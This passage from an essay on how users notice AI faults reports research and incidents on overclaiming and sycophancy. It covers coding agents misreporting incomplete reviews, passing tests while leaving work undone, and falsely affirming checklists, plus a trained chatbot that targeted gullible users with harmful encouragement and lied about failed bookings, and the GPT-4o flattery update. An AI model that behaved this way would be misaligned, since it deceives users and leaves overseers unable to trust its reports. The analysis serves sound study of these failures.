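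Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives a similar measure, taken from Anthropic's documents, for the newer Claude Fable 5. The model wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was also less honest under pressure, because it more often followed instructions to assert something false when the harm seemed small.

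These are large improvements, and the older model's score suggests that the problem was real. Yet in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%). Both results can be right because the tasks differ. A failed test leaves an error message that a model can repeat when it summarises the record, but an unopened file leaves nothing there, so the agent has to compare what it read with what it was supposed to read. Omissions may therefore be hard for the agent to notice, for much the same reason that they are hard for users to notice.

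It's also easier to be frank about a session someone else supplied than about one's own shortcuts, at least if training has rewarded reports that look successful. Nobody has tested which explanation matters more.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming either. They cite OpenAI's explanation for why its model o3 made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. This is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess because OpenAI was diagnosing its own model, but it covers only one case.

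OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have worked on the tasks it covered without generalizing to long file reviews.

Overclaiming could also arise in a model that never fooled a grader. If a model finishes every task in training, "finish the work" and "say that the work is finished" earn the same reward. The difference appears only when users give it a task long or tedious enough that it stops early.

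### Asking directly

Greenblatt found that a simple question often revealed what a report had omitted. When he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the AI typically answered immediately that it had not. The AI that had set up the computers knew that the script had failed.

In another project, an AI built a set of puzzle questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions mistakenly included the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and said nothing was wrong. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the mistake.

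Developers in ordinary sessions sometimes get similar admissions. Yang and colleagues collected 297 cases in which a user challenged part of a report and the agent then admitted that this part was wrong or unsupported. Because they selected only cases with an admission, their collection can't show how often a challenge produces one.

Some admissions might also be sycophancy. A chatbot that answers "You're correct" to every objection will confess to mistakes it hasn't made. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the disputed claims against the records. They identified a specific fault in 339 of the 395 claims, so most of the admissions concerned real faults. The records didn't settle the other 56. Leading questions can still mislead an AI, though. Greenblatt once asked one to look for issues in something that had none, and it took the request as a hint that there was an issue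 and kept asking him where it was.

How someone asks an agent about its work seems to matter. Greenblatt required agents to state that they had worked through a checklist before they could stop, and they sometimes said so when it wasn't true. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested were also instructed to describe what they had covered, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents may treat a required statement as one more step needed to finish, whereas a question from a person afterwards invites them to look back at the work.

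Asking a different AI also helps, but it misses many unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave a model both the reports and the records and asked "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", it found 60% of them. A version given detailed guidance about common faults found 87%.

Direct questions take little effort, and users don't need expertise to ask them. But most people will ask only if they already have some doubt or have made it a habit. It is also unclear how well direct questions work for advice. If Dana asked what the review left out that might ruin her business, a capable chatbot that had read the contract might well mention the hotel's right to cancel, but none of these studies tested a question like that.

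### What a failing program reveals

Users can check software by running it, which usually isn't possible with advice. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a developer reported that a server couldn't find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, which showed that the agent's report was wrong without anyone having to read the code. The agent then found that its new code discarded every instruction for creating a table.

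People also object to this kind of fault, such as being told that a broken program works, whereas they can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. Yang and colleagues used an AI to label the emotions in users' messages, and found dissatisfaction in 40% of messages about the disputed reports, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Part of the difference arises because these users had already decided to complain, but 31% of their messages still showed dissatisfaction when the researchers left out the first complaint. Resolving a dispute took four more messages from the user on average.

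Running a program reveals only the faults that affect what the user tries. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests all passed. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. He found out because he tried the new features soon afterwards.

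Other faults stay hidden until an unusual situation arises. In the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, one agent had to ensure that certain database tables always had the right indexes, which speed up searches. It reported that all tasks were complete, and its tests passed, but the code skipped this step for tables that already had a particular kind of key. A database without an index usually still returns the right answers, only more slowly, and the owner might blame growing traffic or an old computer.

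An incomplete review may never cause a visible failure. If an agent checks a billing service for security problems and leaves a file unopened, the service will run just as well the next day as it would have after a complete review. If a thief later exploits a flaw in that file, the company will learn that the flaw existed, but it won't find out that the agent never opened the file unless someone compares the agent's report with the record of what it read.

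## From one complaint to a public finding

Few users will discover that an agent skipped a file, but a popular AI system has many users, and one may be enough to expose a fault. How much their numbers help depends on what each user can notice and what happens to their complaints.

### What more users add

The expected number of reports of a fault is

N × e × p × r

Here N is the number of users, e is the share of them who meet the fault, p is the chance that a person who meets it notices it, and r is the chance that a person who notices it reports it. The last term also covers whether people mind, since a user who enjoys flattery won't report it. If users act independently, the chance that at least one of them makes a report is

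1 − (1 − epr)^N

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users. It flatters half of them, and it leaves an important caveat out of its advice to one in twenty. Of the people it flatters, 30% notice. Of the people who get the incomplete advice, one in 10,000 notices. In both cases, one in 10,000 of those who notice makes a report. All of these rates are invented, but they show how the terms work together:

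| | Flattery | Missing caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Users who meet it | 500 million | 50 million |
| Users who notice it | 150 million | 5,000 |
| Expected number of reports | 15,000 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one report | Almost 100% | 39% |

The flattery produces 30,000 times as many reports. It is ten times as common, and the remaining factor of 3,000 comes from its being easier to notice.

Doubling the number of users from one billion to two billion would raise the expected number of reports about the missing caveat only from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of at least one report from 39% to 63%. If the original billion noticed missing caveats as readily as they notice flattery, they would file 1,500 reports.

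### A report among other complaints

One report rarely settles anything, and even 50 can get lost among complaints about other things. Suppose the billion users send in a million complaints a week about bad answers of every kind. If they complain independently, chance alone will typically shift the weekly total by about 1,000, so an extra 50 would not be noticeable. Real totals would vary much more, because news stories and new releases affect how often people complain. A 2% swing would be enough to hide even the 15,000 reports of flattery.

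Sorting the complaints into categories makes a small number of extra ones noticeable. Suppose about 100 of the million usually concern drug interactions. That count would typically vary by about ten by chance, so a jump to 150 would stand out. But someone has to think of making drug interactions a category, and users have to describe what went wrong well enough for their complaints to be sorted into it.

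Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose doing this deliberately. People would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, and an organisation would look for patterns in the reports over time. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Dai and colleagues compare two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This may help the customer, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from looking at the complaints together, even though academics have found worrying trends in them. The government agencies that run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) focus less on any single report and more on side effects that people report unusually often after a particular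 vaccine.

Once reports are sorted, a few dozen can be enough to reveal a pattern. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) analyzed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they had arrived. Their test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the vaccinated population. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how large an excess it required. If the test had been running at the time, it would have flagged them between 22 February and 20 April 2021.

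A group can also be over-represented in the reports because its members complain more readily. The paper accounts for this with a bound. If a group's share of the reports is β times its share of the population, and its members file at most b times the average number of reports per real harm, then their risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, a group with 1.75 times its share of the reports, whose members over-report by at most 25%, has at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. b can't be calculated from the reports alone, so somebody has to assume a value or measure it separately.

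The vaccine researchers also had two kinds of help that people outside an AI company usually lack. Doctors had already described myocarditis in individual patients, so the researchers knew which reports to pull out. Government records gave them a good estimate of how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine, whereas nobody outside an AI company knows how many people asked its chatbot about blood thinners in a given week.

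Even with this help, counting reports works better for rare, distinctive harms than for a rise in common ones. Suppose a vaccine causes 50 cases of an illness that would otherwise have affected five people. Doctors will see 55 cases where they expected five. If the vaccine instead causes 50 heart attacks in a population that would have had 20,000 anyway, the increase is 0.25%, well within the range of chance.

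A sudden increase in gushing praise is easier to notice because people aren't used to software that lavishes praise on an ordinary shopping list. An increase in missing caveats and confident mistakes is harder to notice because every chatbot already produces some. If a new model produces 5% more, its users will send in slightly more of the same complaints.

### Blind spots that users share

The formula for the chance of at least one report assumes that each user notices independently of the others, but people who lack the same knowledge will miss the same things.

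Suppose a fault produces five reports on average. If users notice it independently, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. Now suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that nobody can recognise the fault, and a 10% chance that users recognise it ten times as readily as in the first case. The average is still five reports, because 10% of 50 is five, but the chance of getting any report is only about 10%. Adding users barely changes this, since the new users probably have the same blind spot.

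People's expectations of how AI can fail seem to cluster. Li and colleagues gave about half of their 960 participants a task for a fictional chatbot, without describing a failure, and asked what could go wrong. About 27% of the answers mentioned invented information and 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, while few mentioned failures that start with the developer. The study tested which failures people could imagine, not which ones they would notice. Still, it suggests that asking another thousand people would mostly produce the same answers.

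People who actively search for faults can concentrate on the same topics too. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 university students looked for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They filed 164 reports and labelled them by the group affected and the type of harm. Race and gender made up 69% of the group labels, and stereotyping made up 56% of the harm labels, even though the website showed the students which topics others had neglected. Most of the problems may have involved race and gender, and the examples the students saw beforehand may have steered them, but far fewer people were looking for faults outside these topics.

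The people most likely to notice a fault may also avoid the situations in which it occurs. One of Li's participants, given the task of cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, said they had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't in this case, because a mistake could be a matter of life and death. That is sensible, but it means the people who receive dangerous recipes will tend to be less wary. So p has to be the chance of noticing among people who actually encounter the fault.

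### A thousand ratings or one report

Companies also collect ratings, which they can average without reading anything. A company in effect holds a vote when it gives two versions of a model to different users and compares their approval, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when such votes can be trusted. In his jury theorem, each voter independently picks the better of two options with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority. If it is below one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong one:

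| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.93% | 0.07% |

A rater who is right 45% of the time is only slightly worse than a coin flip, but a majority of 1,001 such raters picks the better answer less than one time in a thousand. Collecting more ratings removes the random noise but keeps the shared tendency to prefer the wrong answer, so the company becomes more confident in a mistake.

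Sensible raters can still be right less than half the time. Wen's judges had the passage in front of them and earned more for being right, yet they accepted 65% of the trained reading model's wrong answers. Real raters also aren't independent, which makes the outcome less extreme than the table suggests. If all 1,001 thought exactly alike, the majority would be right 45% of the time, just as a single rater would be.

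A written report can reveal a problem that ratings miss, because only one person has to be right and explain why. Suppose 990 people like the advice to take ibuprofen for a sore knee and 11 pharmacists don't. The average rating will be excellent. But if one of the pharmacists writes that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin, anyone at the company can check that claim.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* draws on interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. One explained that in paid labelling work, you would exclude someone who always disagrees with everyone else. When users are looking for harmful behaviour, that person may be the only one who has found it. Another practitioner thought that a few reports of harm could outweigh a hundred favourable ones.

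The same practitioners explained why companies may prefer the vote anyway. One asked how to find the most valuable information in thousands of written reports. All 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade their leaders and colleagues. When one couldn't say what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, and had only a complicated story to offer, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Another practitioner said that the business side would have to prioritize concerns from a major research institute over those from a single user at a community college. A company can therefore receive a correct report and not act on it.

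Companies can't believe every report, because many will be mistaken. But asking other users to confirm them can bring back the problem with voting. Deng and colleagues had 84 other people check the students' reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter considered the picture harmful, and the most common reason for disagreement was unclear writing. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people in minority groups with few members among the checkers. A company that acted only on majority agreement would have discarded these reports.

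### What users have found that experts missed

Users sometimes build a convincing public case by themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* traces how this happened with the program Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. In September 2020 a user posted a picture of himself next to a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him, even after he swapped the two sides of the picture.

Other users then ran their own tests. Some posted long pictures with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that the program might favour McConnell's red tie, users swapped the ties and got McConnell again. Twitter had said it tested the program for bias before using it. After the users' tests and the press coverage that followed, it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

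Another company had spent many months removing gender and racial bias from a program that writes captions for pictures. The team learned only after release that the program labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious buildings as "churches". Users of Google Translate found that it turned a Persian word for condolences into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Anyone who knew what a synagogue looks like, or who read Persian, could recognise the relevant fault, and a large public includes many such people.

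These examples show that users can find what experts miss, but not how often they do. The researchers collected 15 cases by starting with prominent ones they already knew and searching the news and social media for others. A fault that no user had noticed could not have entered the collection.

A visible fault can also attract little attention. In January 2019, more than a year before the tests with McConnell and Obama, a user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a picture of two women and two men had cut off both women's heads and neither of the men's. Only a handful of people joined the discussion, and it had little effect. The users who started the two discussions had similarly large followings. The researchers suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but they leave the question open.

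Whether users can talk to each other seems to matter as well. Small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their favourable reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum, and the dispute eventually led to almost 700 lawsuits. None succeeded, and nobody ever proved the bias. On the hotel site Booking.com, guests who gave the lowest possible mark in every category found that the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could reproduce this fault, but guests had no place on the site to discuss it, so they wrote about it in their hotel reviews, and it got little publicity. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

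The Yelp owners also had more at stake, so the forum may explain only part of the difference. The amount of public attention did not reliably indicate which accusation was true.

In most of these cases, somebody had a grievance. The business owners were losing customers, and the angry guests couldn't give the score they wanted. Users who like a gamed answer have no such grievance, so the Apple Card is a closer comparison. An entrepreneur found that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed their taxes jointly. He benefited from the difference, and would have had no reason to complain if he hadn't been able to compare her card with his.

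### Why a pattern needs comparison

One example is sometimes enough to establish a fault. When Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas, it didn't matter how often this happened, because it should never have happened. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* distinguishes such cases from those that need many examples. For example, the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. To find out whether this was discrimination or chance, she had to search for many names common among Black people and compare the results with those for other names.

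Detecting approval gaming almost always requires comparing many replies, since a single kind or agreeable reply may be deserved. The comparison is easy for flattery. If a thousand people post screenshots in which the same chatbot calls their plans visionary, readers can tell that some of the praise is undeserved.

Dai and colleagues, in their work on aggregated reporting, think this helps explain why complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy spread so fast in April 2025. The behaviour seemed to affect everyone, and posts about it were funny or alarming. They suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of how many people agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT. These accounts were more serious and reached national magazines, but they remained individual stories,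 which Dai and colleagues consider less persuasive evidence of a pattern.

Cases where a chatbot agrees with the user are harder to match across users. Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot about rent control. One says she thinks it keeps housing affordable, the other says he thinks it causes shortages, and the chatbot tells each of them that they have understood the issue well. Both answers are reasonable and cite real considerations. Only someone who sees both will realise that the chatbot was agreeing with whatever the user already thought, and the neighbours have no reason to show each other answers they are happy with.

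The students who used WeAudit had a similar experience with pictures. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the program's pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside pictures of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. Others found problems only when they looked back through their earlier requests. In all, 74% of the 164 reports relied on comparing requests. The website encouraged this by showing two sets of pictures side by side, so people would probably make fewer comparisons without it. The students were also looking for faults because researchers had asked them to.

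Missing caveats are even harder to notice. The review of Dana's bakery plan omits the hotel's right to cancel, and the advice about the sore knee omits the danger of bleeding. If both came from the same chatbot, it might have left out both warnings because evaluators had marked warnings down. But the two answers share no phrase that a reader could match. Someone would have to know the contract and the medicine, work out what each answer should have included, and then suspect a connection.

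### Answers that fit the user

Users can confirm each other's reports only if the model treats those users alike. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training on users' ratings could produce a model that treats users differently.

The researchers trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot also received a short description of each user, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it and the others as independent.

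Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had instructed it to treat the two groups differently, but doing so earned the most approval. The result also held when the descriptions no longer called the users gullible, so the exact wording of the cue didn't matter much.

Targeting of this kind reduces the number of reports. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users gives harmful encouragement to 2% of them at random, 30% of those people notice, and one in 10,000 of those who notice reports it. The expected number of reports is 600. If the chatbot instead chooses the 2% who are least likely to notice, and only one in 1,000 of them does, the expected number falls to two. These rates are invented too, but the direction of the change follows from the experiment, because the people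 who would have objected never see the behaviour.

The two reports would also be hard to confirm. Suppose a woman posts a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged her brother to go back to using heroin, and thousands of readers try the same question and get sensible, cautious advice. They might reasonably conclude that she invented the conversation or that it was a fluke. Asking again in a new conversation can reveal ordinary agreement, but it may not help the brother if the chatbot remembers what he has told it before.

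Tests designed by experts did not reliably detect the problem either. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before the training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the models' scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

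Another attempted remedy made the fault harder for users to notice. In a second setting, the chatbot had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Because users disliked hearing about the error, the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A traveller would discover the lie by the time they reached the airport. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes and began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who took that advice would stay at home and never learn that the booking had failed.

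The experiment used no real people, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The results therefore show that ordinary training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but not that any public chatbot does it. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the hired evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves, which is another reason their ratings are riskier to train on.

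When Williams and colleagues asked language models to judge the conversations, the models could recognise the openly harmful replies in the therapy setting but often missed the subtler steering in the booking setting. A check like this has to use conversations similar to those the model being checked was trained on, because other questions may never bring out the behaviour. For a model trained on users' ratings, those are the users' own conversations, which the public can't read.

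## Deployed systems and who noticed their faults

The best-documented case of approval gaming in a public chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, so most users got the change without choosing it. They complained almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. Users seem to have exposed the fault quickly after deployment, but their ratings had probably helped cause it, and a trial with users had persuaded OpenAI to release the update.

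### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

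Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guesses at how this happened. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer rather than choosing between two, so OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict the thumbs. He argues that training on several rewards at once improves whichever is easiest to raise, and that the thumbs reward was probably too easy. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, but they may often click thumbs-up because a reply is pleasant.

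OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline tests, which don't involve real users, cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although flattering people is against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

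The company ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the chatbot. The users seemed to like the new model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had spent time chatting with the model, and a few said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good scores, and the testers couldn't fully explain their feeling. OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

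Lambert has some sympathy for the company. He estimates that it had hundreds of measurements to consider, and researchers are used to trusting a measurement over a hunch. Still, the testers had a vague sense that something was wrong before the model's release, and this became a specific complaint afterward.

### Three days in public

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) quotes OpenAI's release notes, which mentioned "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. Altman announced on X that the update had improved its "intelligence and personality". This hinted to users that the personality had changed, but the company hadn't suggested that they look for flattery. The first people to complain noticed the flattery unprompted, while those who complained later had usually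 seen other people's posts.

When a user said that GPT-4o felt like a "yes-man", Altman replied that "it glazes too much" (slang for gushing praise) and promised a fix. On Sunday he wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

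OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, but it doesn't say how much the public complaints influenced the decision compared with data only it could see. The complaints clearly had some influence, since Altman answered them in public and OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked everyone who had spoken up.

The complaints had also begun before this update. On 22 April, two days before the rollout, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users found GPT-4o too eager to please after an update on 27 March. Some of their Reddit threads had thousands of upvotes. In February, members of OpenAI's model behaviour team had told The Verge that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise". So the company knew about the fault before it released a version that made it worse. Despite the earlier complaints, it withdrew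 an update only in response to a sudden increase in flattery.

### What the first complaints quoted

Most of the earliest complaints that spread widely were about flattery. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025) records a screenshot from 26 April in which the chatbot told a user, "You're not just cooking — you're grilling on the surface of the sun". In another, posted on Reddit the same day, the chatbot told a user that they had said something deep and were "1000% right". That post got more than 26,000 upvotes in two days. The next day, a user posted an exchange in which he pointed out the flattery and the chatbot congratulated him on being more self-aware than most people.

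Other users tested the chatbot with material that didn't deserve praise. According to VentureBeat (2025), one asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, and the model estimated it at 130 to 145. Another submitted a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. Willison (2025) recounts in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that the model called the idea genius and, according to the Reddit post's title, recommended investing $30,000. The poster also shared the prompt, so anyone could try it.

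More dangerously, the update also endorsed bad decisions and false beliefs. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls. The chatbot replied "good for you" and said it was proud of them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when another user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". A third user posted screenshots that he described as an open endorsement of terrorism.

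These examples appeared in news reports on 28 and 29 April, slightly later than the first jokes about flattery. At least some came from people testing the chatbot. The medication message was an example prompt from an account that often criticises AI, and VentureBeat later described its author as pretending to have paranoid delusions. A person who really believed in the radio signals would probably have read the reply and felt that somebody finally understood.

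One complaint did concern real advice, but it came from a bystander, a Reddit user whose friend was asking ChatGPT about relationship problems. The user thought ChatGPT used to be good at this, but now it told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The user could compare the new advice with the old and had nothing to gain from hearing that the friend was right.

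The surviving record probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of complaint. An encyclopedia of internet jokes collects funny screenshots, and someone may have complained about harmful advice on the first day without attracting attention. But OpenAI's own statements followed the same order. Altman called the model "annoying", and the company first described it as overly flattering or agreeable, though it added that such behaviour could cause distress. The company did not say until its longer account of 2 May that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

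Withdrawing the update fixed both the gushing tone and the harmful advice because the update had introduced both. The tone led people to try the more serious tests and made the results easy to recognise. If the model had encouraged the same decisions in a sober tone, fewer people would have had a reason to test it, and the harmful advice would probably have continued for longer.

Asking the chatbot about its own behaviour was little help. When BGR's writer asked it on 28 April, it denied being sycophantic. He then had it search the web, where it found the weekend's complaints, and it agreed that sycophancy was a real problem. But it could have been repeating the search results or agreeing with him.

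### How the same public could approve and object

ChatGPT's users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped train the update, produced the favourable results in the trial, and made the complaints that exposed the fault. These may have been different people. OpenAI hasn't published how many people took part in the trial or whether any of them later changed their minds.

Users may well have liked the more flattering answers at first. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the ChatGPT update to New Coke. Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 after people preferred the new taste in blind tests, then brought back the original when customers protested. Piper guessed that a more flattering answer wins when people compare two answers, but that users hate flattery when every answer contains it. OpenAI similarly says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't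 fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this account, the early ratings were sincere, but the company collected them too soon.

Alternatively, most users may have kept liking the update while a minority hated it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even 5% of them objecting would have meant 25 million people. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the average across all conversations would have been favourable even though the complaints were right.

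The two groups were also answering different questions. OpenAI admits that its trial lacked the signals to measure sycophancy in enough detail, whereas the people who complained in writing named it. Someone in a trial also usually sees only the replies they receive, not other people's screenshots, and may believe that the praise is meant for them in particular.

These explanations could all be partly true, and they have different remedies. A longer trial would help if people tire of flattery, but not if most of them never do. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, argued that sycophancy is the inevitable result of using A/B tests to shape a chatbot's personality, and that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. Lambert attributes the episode to an error in training and measurement, though he thinks developers will never fully solve the problems of training on human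 preferences.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. The second promise gives the testers' unease more weight than it had in April.

### When users wanted the warmer model back

Less than four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, and users protested the loss of GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users got no transition period. Old GPT-4o conversations continued in GPT-5 when users reopened them. On 8 August Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the paid Plus plan, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. Platformer called the protest the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

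Many of the protesters missed the model's manner. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said that their work depended on it. Some posts did both, and 59% fitted none of the study's categories. One user had named their chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another wrote "A lot of smart people are assholes" to explain why they didn't care whether the new model was smarter.

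Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, which includes OpenAI's final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. The study used a language model to sort 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
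|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

These reasons don't show that the protesters wanted a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update within days, so the version they lost in August was a different one. Neither study checked whether GPT-4o's warm replies were accurate. Some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice also made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. Users might have protested in similar terms if OpenAI had suddenly removed a blunt model they relied on.

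Some users wanted ChatGPT to agree with them. In an interview that Windows Central quotes, Altman said he thought it was great that ChatGPT had become "less of a yes man", but that some users had begged him to reverse the change. They told him that nobody in their lives had ever supported them. Like the people who chose sycophantic chatbots in experiments, these users had noticed the behaviour and didn't regard it as a fault.

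It is hard to tell how many users felt this way. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied came from 6,270, while roughly 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users who were glad to see GPT-4o go had no reason to use the hashtag. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure is also a poor measure of what people wanted, because only paying users had been promised access and they had to select the model themselves.

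OpenAI says the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. In April users had complained that the company's chatbot was too eager to please, and in August they complained that the replacement was too cold. Both complaints could be right, because the April update and GPT-5 were different models. But the size of a protest measures how strongly people feel about a change, and people can feel strongly about losing a habit that was bad for them. Wu quotes a November 2025 post in which an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

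In both months, users noticed a sudden change in a chatbot they knew well. They could compare Friday's replies with Wednesday's, or GPT-5's with GPT-4o's. The comparison would have been less clear if a model had become a little more agreeable each month.

### Glue on pizza and advice for cancer patients

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had two waves of public criticism. Different people noticed the faults each time.

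The first came in May 2024, shortly after Google made the summaries available to everyone in the United States. Fortune (2024) reports that users quickly found absurd answers. One recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce, and others listed the health benefits of eating rocks and of running with scissors. Users could recognise these mistakes from common knowledge, and the answers were funny enough to share.

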